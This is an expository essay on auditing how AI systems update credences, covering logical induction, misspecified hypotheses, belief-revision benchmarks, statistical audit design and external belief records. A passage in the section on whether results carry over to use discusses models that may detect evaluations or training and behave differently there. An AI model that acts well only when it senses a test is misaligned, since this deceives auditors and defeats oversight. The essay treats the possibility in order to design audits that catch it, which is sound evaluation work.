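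In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction as a standard for such reasoners. It treats credences as prices. A ticket on "8,051 is prime" pays $1 if the statement is true, and a reasoner with a credence of 0.4 will buy or sell it for 40 cents. Each day the reasoner posts new prices, and a theorem prover publishes more proofs. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money.

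Suppose a reasoner gives each number that passes the three simple checks a 0.6 probability of being prime, when only 40% of them are. A trader who sells a ticket on each of 1,000 such numbers receives $600 and pays out $400. The trader's profits would grow for ever, so the reasoner has to lower its prices. If no fast method can tell which of the numbers are prime, the prices should settle at about 0.4. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the credences of a reasoner who meets the standard settle down over time and obey the probability axioms in the limit. Their algorithm for meeting the standard is far too slow to use.

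The standard concerns long-run behaviour, so no finite record can violate it. An auditor can still use its method by writing a few simple trading strategies, running them against a system's credences on questions that will later be settled, and checking whether any of them keeps making money. The auditor has to choose the strategies beforehand, because in hindsight some strategy would always have won.

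Limited reasoning excuses a model for being unsure whether 8,051 is prime if it hasn't factored the number. It doesn't excuse a model that assigns probability 0.4 to "8,051 is prime" and 0.8 to "8,051 is not prime", or one that goes back to 0.4 for "8,051 is prime" while the factors are in its context.

### Hypotheses that leave out the truth

Suppose a coin lands heads two-thirds of the time, but a reasoner considers only two hypotheses, a rate of 3/4 and a rate of 1/4. If she conditionalises, she multiplies her odds on 3/4 by 3 after each head and divides them by 3 after each tail. Heads are more common, so she becomes almost certain of 3/4 and keeps predicting heads with probability 0.75. If the coin were fair, the hypotheses would be equally wrong and her credences would never settle. Starting from even odds, her credence in 3/4 would be about 0.99 whenever heads led by four and 0.5 whenever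 tails caught up.

Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, prove that a more cautious rule can do better:

new credence = (1 − γ) × old credence + γ × credence by Bayes' rule

The weight γ shrinks as observations accumulate, for example to 1/n on the nth toss. The reasoner's predictions then approach those of whichever mixture of her hypotheses is closest to the truth. With this coin, her credence in the rate of 3/4 settles at 5/6, and she predicts heads with probability 2/3. From 5/6, Bayes' rule would move her credence to 0.94 after a head and 0.63 after a tail. The fall is twice as large as the rise, but heads are twice as common as tails, so the changes cancel on average. The shrinking weight reduces the random swings around 5/6.

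The cautious rule can also do worse than conditionalisation, as another of their examples shows when adapted to the well. Suppose strips turn red two-thirds of the time if there is lead and one-third of the time if there isn't, but the owner has the colours backwards and believes the figures are 10% and 90%. If her well has lead, conditionalisation makes her certain that it doesn't, while the cautious rule leaves her with a credence of 0.29 that it does. If she instead believes the figures are 90% and 10%, she exaggerates the strips' accuracy but is right about which colour indicates lead. Conditionalisation then leads her to the truth, while the cautious rule leaves her credence in lead at 0.71.

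Not every kind of under-updating offers this protection. Uniform under-updating leads to the same certainty as conditionalisation, only more slowly. Bervoets and colleagues attribute the difference between uniform under-updating and their own rule to the scale on which each under-reacts, which is logarithmic for the former and linear for theirs. They also say that their rule under-reacts more.

A Bayesian can reply that the set of hypotheses was too small, since a conditionaliser who also considered every rate between 1/4 and 3/4 would have learned the rate of 2/3. Adding hypotheses is the better solution for a coin, but nobody can list every hypothesis about an election or a patient. In Chen and colleagues' tests of language models, heuristic updates beat exact Bayesian ones, which suggests that this problem matters in practice.

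The cautious rule would fail a comparison with the reasoner's own likelihoods, and its result depends on the order of the evidence. It still has the martingale property under her own predictions, because a fraction of a change that averages zero also averages zero.

### Thinking of a new explanation

Suppose the owner of a well knows that the water contains lead and blames either the pipes (credence 0.6) or the pump (0.4). She then remembers that a paint store once stood next door and realises that it could also be the source. Conditionalisation can't give this new hypothesis a credence, because it only revises credences she already has and can't raise one from zero. One natural proposal is to keep the ratio between the old hypotheses. If she gives the paint store 0.25, the pipes fall to 0.45 and the pump to 0.3, which is still 3 to 2. An auditor can check this ratio, unless the new hypothesis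 also changes what she would expect to see if the pipes or the pump were to blame.

She could have reserved some credence for "something else" in advance, and given the paint store a share of that. But "something else" makes no definite predictions. Suppose she reserves 0.02 for it, and a laboratory then finds a mixture of metals that had a probability of 0.001 whether the pipes or the pump were to blame. If "something else" gave that mixture a probability of 0.05, her credence in it should rise to just over a half. If it gave 0.005, her credence should rise to only 0.09. She has no good way to choose between these likelihoods, so an auditor can't use either to calculate a reference posterior. The odds between the pipes and the pump should stay the same in both cases, because the pipes and the pump made the finding equally likely.

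### Ambiguous evidence

These objections mostly leave the martingale property intact, but Dorst (2023) rejects it as a general requirement in *Rational Polarization*. He argues that when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is rational to be unsure how to interpret it, a person can rationally expect her credence to move in a particular direction.

In his main example, a fair coin decides whether a string of letters and blanks can be completed to make an English word. Haley has seven seconds to look for one. If there is a word, she finds it half the time. On the standard Bayesian account, not finding one should lower her credence from 1/2 to 1/3. Dorst thinks that she should also respond to whether the string looks like a word, even though she can't tell for certain whether it does:

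| Case | Probability | Standard credence in a word | Dorst's credence in a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

On Dorst's account, Haley can expect her credence to rise from 0.5 to 0.58 on average. She should still welcome the update, because it never leaves her further from the truth than the standard one and sometimes leaves her closer. Its expected squared error is 0.08, compared with 0.17 for the standard update and 0.25 if she doesn't look at all. Dorst proves that if having rational credences always means being certain which credences are rational, then the updates worth having are exactly those with the martingale property. Without that certainty, an update can be worth having even if it lacks the martingale property, as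 Haley's does.

Haley has a credence of 2/3 only when there is a word, so one could object that she could notice her own credence and become certain. Dorst answers that the table gives the credences it would be rational for her to have. Even if she has the rational credence and knows what it is, she can doubt that it is the rational one. But an auditor with readings from many strings could soon learn that 2/3 always means a word. Over 1,000 strings, Haley's credences would also add up to about 583 words when there were about 500, so the auditor could correct them.

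Dorst includes searching one's own reasoning for a flaw among the tasks that resemble a word search. This suggests a defence for a language model whose credence drifts predictably as it reasons, but the defence applies only if the drift can be expected to improve accuracy. It fits the results of He and colleagues' forecasting tests poorly, because larger Martingale Scores went with worse accuracy. Expected gains in accuracy at each step also don't guarantee a good end point, since Dorst proves that a long series of updates can predictably lead a person to an extreme opinion on a subject even if she expects each update to make her more accurate on it.

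### Beliefs without degrees

Some systems have no credences to read, such as a database that either contains a statement or doesn't. The main theory of how to revise all-or-nothing beliefs is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains, AGM represents a belief state as a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. It then sets out postulates for revising the set when a new sentence arrives, including these:

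- Success: the new set contains the new sentence.
- Consistency: the new set contains no contradiction, unless the new sentence is itself contradictory.
- Inclusion: the new set contains nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs together with the new sentence.
- Preservation: if the new sentence is compatible with the old beliefs, none of them disappears.
- Extensionality: logically equivalent sentences have the same effect.

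A perfect conditionaliser can violate Preservation. Suppose the well owner counts as believing anything to which she gives a credence of at least 0.85. Before the test, she believes that the strip will not miss any lead in her well, because her credence that there is lead and the strip will not turn red is only 0.04. A laboratory then tells her that there is lead. This contradicts nothing she believed, but it raises her credence in a miss to 0.2, so her credence that the strip will not miss lead falls from 0.96 to 0.8 and she stops believing it.

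She can't violate Inclusion in the same way. If her credence in H after learning E is at least 0.85, then her credence in "either E is false or H is true" was already at least that high. So she already believed this sentence, and together with E it entails H. An Inclusion failure is therefore evidence against conditionalisation too, provided the system's stated beliefs follow a fixed threshold.

*AGM-Bench* tests seven language models on these postulates in 2,400 artificial reasoning scenarios. All the models usually satisfied Success and Consistency but systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. The benchmark uses Preservation to test whether unrelated beliefs stay unchanged. Conditionalisation also requires credences to stay unchanged when evidence is irrelevant, so the Preservation failures are errors under both standards, unlike the owner's.

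The benchmark also tests repeated revision. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) explains that the original AGM theory covers only single revisions and that Adnan Darwiche and Pearl added postulates for sequences. One of these implies that someone who hears that a strip was red, and then that it was not red, should end up with the same beliefs as someone who heard only the second report. The models in *AGM-Bench* often kept information that a later statement had retracted, and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Two models trained to reason, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster over a sequence. Both date from early 2025, so newer reasoning models may behave differently.

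A benchmark of this kind needs cases where the right response is to change nothing. *Belief Revision* (2024), an earlier test of language models, averages accuracy on questions where the model should revise its answer and questions where it should keep it, so a model that always revises scores at most 50%. Using AGM as the standard doesn't avoid the problem of limited reasoning. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) points out that theories of belief revision typically assume agents who know every logical consequence of their beliefs, and that AGM and similar theories cannot represent partial belief.

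### Which checks still count

| Situation | Failures that may be innocent | Checks that still count |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain evidence | Missing the posterior for certain evidence; order effects under Jeffrey's rule | Whether the credence in H fits the measured credence in E |
| Judgement without a proposition | Missing the reference posterior; moving without new evidence | Whether credences drift on average; whether any rise from zero |
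| Limited reasoning | Moving after a calculation; missing distant consequences | Coherence on simple statements; simple trading strategies |
| Missing hypotheses | Mismatch with the system's own likelihoods; order effects | The martingale property under the system's own predictions; accuracy |
| A new hypothesis | Lower credence in every old hypothesis | Odds between the old hypotheses |
| Ambiguous evidence | Drift in a predictable direction | Whether the drift improves accuracy |
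| All-or-nothing beliefs | Dropping a belief that the new evidence makes less probable | Success, Consistency and Inclusion; whether unrelated beliefs stay put |

The auditor can look for evidence that each excuse applies. A system that under-updates because its hypotheses are incomplete should predict better than a conditionaliser with the same hypotheses, and a system that changed its credences because it did a calculation should be able to reproduce the calculation. None of these cases excuses a system whose confidence reliably rises when a user is polite and whose predictions get worse as a result.

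## Designing an audit and interpreting its result

An auditor who has decided that conditionalisation is the right standard for a system must still choose what to measure, how often, and how large an error to allow. Suppose a water company plans to use a chatbot to advise well owners, and an auditor has to check how the chatbot updates on test-strip results.

### A plan written in advance

The auditor should write the plan before taking any readings. Otherwise, it would be easy to explain away a surprising result by changing the evidence proposition or the tolerance. The plan could look like this:

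1. State the hypotheses and the evidence. The prompt gives a 20% prior for lead, says that strips turn red for 80% of wells with lead and 20% without, and reports three independent strips, two red and one not. One red strip cancels the one that stayed pale, so the reference posterior is 0.5.
2. Set the tolerance. Suppose treatment is worth its cost above a credence of 0.3. With a tolerance of 0.05, a chatbot that passes will on average fall on the right side of 0.3 whenever the reference posterior is below 0.25 or above 0.35.
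3. Read the credence in the form that owners will see, with the product's own instructions, temperature and reasoning setting. Decide how to count refusals.
4. Vary what should not matter. Four wordings, with the pale strip first or last, and four fresh conversations for each combination make 32 readings.
5. Run the controls.
6. Report the average error with its sign, the spread of the errors, the gradient if the evidence varies in strength, and the worst wording. A correlation alone can hide a large error in one direction.

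One control replaces the strips with irrelevant evidence, such as the colour of the well cover, which should leave the credence at 0.2. If the chatbot's average credence is 0.27 instead, something other than relevant evidence is raising it, and may be affecting the main readings too.

If the weights are available, the auditor can run the same analysis on an untrained network. A measure that gives such a network a good score is faulty. It also helps to include a case where the score should fall. In their flight task, Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced three of the traveller's choices with random ones, and both trained models agreed with the Bayesian Assistant significantly less often. An unchanged score would have cast doubt on the test.

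The last control is a simulated Bayesian, a short program that computes every reference posterior exactly and adds as much noise as the real readings contain. Because of the noise, even this program will not get a perfect score. If the correct posterior is 0.06 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the program's readings average about 0.08 because probabilities cannot go below 0. This looks like slight under-updating. Noise also inflates the average KL divergence, which is never negative. At a reference posterior of 0.5, the program's average divergence is about 0.03 bits, the same as for a noiseless system that always answers 0.4.

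### How many readings to take

The number of readings depends on the noise and on the smallest error the auditor wants to detect:

number of readings = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / error)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an error of the stated size. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and an error of 0.05, the result is 5.6 squared, or about 32. Detecting a change between two noisy readings, as in the control with the well cover, takes twice as many pairs:

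| Average error or change to detect | Readings against a known posterior | Pairs of readings before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 32 | 63 |
| 0.02 | 196 | 392 |
| 0.01 | 784 | 1,568 |

Failing to detect an error is not enough for a pass, because with only five readings an auditor would miss an error of 0.05 four times in five. The auditor should declare a pass only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the average error lies between −0.05 and 0.05. With 32 readings, the interval extends 0.029 either side of the observed average, so that average must be within 0.021 of zero. A chatbot with no error would pass about 76% of the time with 32 readings, and just over 80% of the time with 35.

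Comparisons within the 32 readings have less statistical power. With 16 readings in each order, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between the orders and could easily miss a smaller one.

Repeating one case also gives no information about other cases, so no number of repeats is enough to detect an average error across cases. Suppose the chatbot's error varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.08, on top of the noise in each reading. One reading from each of 52 different cases is then enough to detect an average error of 0.05.

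If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Tsvilodub and colleagues used Holm's correction for this problem. For 20 comparisons, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

### Noise that looks like under-updating

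Averaging reduces random error in a mean, but noise biases a gradient however many cases the auditor collects. The bias arises because the auditor calculates the expected updates from measured likelihood ratios. Here is a perfect updater whose log likelihood ratios the auditor measures with an error of 1 in either direction:

| True log likelihood ratio | Observed update | Measured log likelihood ratio |
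|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 |

The slope is the sum of the products of the last two columns, 4, divided by the sum of the squares in the last column, 8. The system therefore appears to have a gradient of 0.5 when its true gradient is 1. In general:

fitted gradient = true gradient × true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

The noise variance here equals the true variance, which halves the gradient.

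The correlation limits how much of a low gradient such noise can explain. If the errors are random and independent of everything else, the true gradient is at most the fitted gradient divided by the squared correlation, because the squared correlation cannot exceed the share of the measured variance that is real. For the larger Llama model that Imran and colleagues tested, this limit is 0.457 / 0.739² = 0.84. For the larger models in the other four families, it is between 0.74 and 0.93. Random noise could therefore explain much, but not all, of these models' apparent under-updating. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the limit is above 1, so noise could explain all of its apparent under-updating.

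The auditor can correct a gradient for measurement error by measuring every likelihood ratio twice, in different wordings. The correlation between the two sets estimates the share of the variance in the measurements that is not due to error. If the correlation is 0.8, a fitted gradient of 0.6 implies a true gradient of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Errors common to both wordings would raise the correlation and make this correction too small.

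### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the auditor can read | Tests this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Stated probabilities, repeated answers, choices | Comparison with a known posterior; coherence; order and wording; consistency with stated likelihoods |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each short answer; the probability of a given text under each hypothesis | Self-consistency with likelihoods for real text; martingale tests without noise in each reading |
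| Activations and weights | Probe readings; the effects of changing activations | Whether the network represents a belief; whether its output depends on that belief; comparison with an untrained network |

The auditor can carry out most of the water company's plan using only the model's answers. But an auditor who works through a public interface can't be sure that the model stayed the same between readings. Taking the prior and posterior readings in a random, mixed order prevents a change to the model from looking like an update.

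Token probabilities are useful mainly because they take fewer queries than sampling answers. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, the share of "Yes" in 24 sampled answers has a standard deviation of 0.1, while a single query for the token probability returns exactly 0.6. Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for this reason.

Next-token probabilities, though exact, may still measure the wrong thing. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that these probabilities can be sharp while the system is uncertain about whatever its decision depends on. For example, a model might assign a probability near 1 to beginning its reply with "The" while being highly uncertain about what caused a fault.

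Tsvilodub and colleagues used answers and token probabilities to test their models' behaviour. They used activations to test whether the models represented the right beliefs, acted on them and computed choices from them as a Bayesian would.

### Whether the result carries over to use

A model could recognise a prompt that states a prior and two error rates as an exam question and work through Bayes' rule, but rely on a cruder habit when a worried owner writes that her strip went red. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) cite 2025 research on models that detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, and 2026 work on whether models might also detect training. LawZero, a nonprofit where several of them work, describes one way this might happen. During training, developers have used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a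 network, and they sometimes add Gaussian noise when a network is in use. A model that could distinguish the two might recognise training regardless of its input. This research doesn't show that any model follows Bayes' rule only in tests, but an auditor should check for that possibility.

The auditor can put the same facts into an exam-style prompt and an ordinary message, then compare the model's credences. Detecting a difference of 0.05 in the average credence takes about 63 conversations of each kind. If the averages agree, the model may update the same way in both, or it may have classified both as tests.

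The chatbot is less likely to recognise a test built from a real message. The auditor can take an owner's message that reports a red strip, change only the result, and give each version to a fresh copy of the chatbot. A red strip multiplies the odds of lead by 4 and a pale one divides them by 4, so the two copies' odds should differ by a factor of 16. The auditor doesn't need to know the prior, as long as nothing else in the message changes how informative the strip is.

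Rare failures are harder to find. If 300 randomly chosen conversations contain no serious error, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. A chatbot that handles 10,000 conversations a month could still make a serious error in nearly 100 of them.

### Keeping the update outside the model

The auditor's job is easier if the system stores its prior, likelihoods and posterior outside the language model. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, built a system of this kind for twenty questions. At each turn, a program asks the language model for a varied list of candidates. It then obtains the model's probability for each past answer if a given candidate were correct, and discards the candidate if any of these probabilities is too low. The remaining candidates get equal credences, and the program uses them to choose the next question:

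expected gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the candidate were known

Bayesian experimental design chooses questions by their expected information gain. In one illustration, the answer to whether a mystery celebrity is European has an uncertainty of 0.97 bits, which falls to 0.17 once the celebrity is known, so the expected gain is 0.80 bits. Asking whether the celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal gains only 0.01 bits, because the answer would be a guess even for a known person. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) explains that the method's explicit prior and likelihood allow a designer to evaluate an experiment before collecting any data.

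GPT-4o identified the animal in 93% of games with the full system and in 45% when it simply asked its own questions. When the program skipped the filtering and used the model's in-context beliefs, success fell to 25%.

The result also depended on which probabilities the program took from the model. A program can take the model's credence in each candidate and the probability of each answer given that candidate, or it can take the probability of each answer and the credence in each candidate given that answer. A coherent reasoner would give the same joint probabilities both ways, but a language model generally does not. Choudhury and colleagues chose the first method because a model's uncertainty is easier to measure over a few answers than over every possible animal. With the second method, GPT-4o's success rate was 70%.

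The filtering departs from full conditionalisation. Suppose two candidates have equal credences, and the latest answer has a probability of 0.95 under one and 0.3 under the other. Conditionalisation would give them credences of 0.76 and 0.24, but if the cut-off is 0.2, the program keeps both and gives each 0.5. An auditor can find this departure by reading the stored numbers, without inferring an update rule from the system's behaviour.

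Filbry and colleagues found that modern reasoning models could do this task comparably well while making the full belief update themselves, so such strict controls may no longer be necessary. They still recommend keeping an explicit record of beliefs, so that the beliefs stay coherent between conversations and people can inspect them.

Papamarkou and colleagues would apply the same idea to systems that coordinate several language models and tools. A separate controller keeps a credence in something it needs to know, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests, and treats each model's message as evidence:

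new credence ∝ old credence × (probability of the message given the outcome)^α

The exponent α is lower for sources that are unreliable or that repeat one another. Suppose three copies of a model all approve the code, and each approval has a likelihood ratio of 4. Treating the approvals as independent would move a credence of 0.5 to 0.98. If the copies always agree, three approvals provide no more evidence than one, and the credence should be 0.8. Setting α to 1/3 for each approval gives this result.

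The controller also logs its beliefs and decisions, so an auditor can recompute every step. Papamarkou and colleagues offer these designs as starting points and name incorrect likelihoods and correlated evidence as the main limitations.

### A predictor trained to approximate the posterior

Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor, part of a design called Scientist AI, whose training target is the posterior obtained by conditioning a broad prior on a fixed dataset. The predictor would take a question in ordinary language and return a probability.

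The dataset would record most text as acts of communication. For example, it would record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, and the truth of that claim would be a separate hypothesis with its own probability. Only direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of computations would be recorded as facts. If this works, the predictor should treat a well owner's remark that she thinks her well contains lead as evidence about the well, without any tendency to agree with her.

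A second component proposes intermediate statements, and the predictor gives each a probability and averages over them. An auditor could check whether the answer follows from these numbers. If the predictor gives 0.4 to "the pipes are old", 0.35 to lead if the pipes are old, and 0.1 to lead if they are not, its probability of lead should be 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.2. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, so the order of the questions should not affect its answers.

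Training would never reward the predictor for the effects its answers have when people use them. Under this and other assumptions, Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. Before training, some share of the predictors at each level of training error is dangerous. The limit is the largest of these shares multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase such a share. They argue on theoretical grounds that both numbers are small.

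LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents a formal safety case, but important parts of the design do not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for converting text into acts of communication, but no completed algorithm. They accept that the target posterior may be wrong if the prior or the data are poor, and that the network might hold beliefs it can't put into words. They also say that an outsider would find it difficult to certify from behaviour alone that training ignored the effects of the predictor's answers. An auditor would therefore need access to the training process. Nobody could calculate the full target posterior exactly, so tests against a known answer would have to use much smaller problems.

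### Checking the likelihoods and the actions

A record can follow Bayes' rule and still be worthless if a language model supplies the likelihoods after seeing the evidence. To justify raising a hypothesis's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, the model only has to report a likelihood ratio of 16. The system should therefore store a probability for every possible result under each hypothesis before the result arrives. The probabilities for each hypothesis must sum to 1.

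Even likelihoods fixed in advance may be wrong, and checking them takes a lot of data. Suppose a controller's log shows that a reviewing model approved 40 of 100 pieces of code that passed their tests and 10 of 100 that failed. The estimated likelihood ratio for an approval is 4, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.1 to 7.5. From a prior of 0.5, the correct posterior could be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.88. For rare or one-off evidence, there may be no log to check.

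The auditor must also check whether the system acts on the record. If ordinary code selects the action from the stored posterior, anyone can confirm this by reading the code. But if a language model reads the record and writes the advice, the advice may not depend on the posterior. The water company's auditor could give the chatbot the same owner's message many times, with a stored credence of 0.1 in half of the conversations and 0.6 in the rest. Treatment is worth its cost when the credence is above 0.3, so the chatbot should recommend it only when the credence is 0.6. If it recommends treatment equally often at both credences, then even if the record is accurate, the advice does not depend on it.
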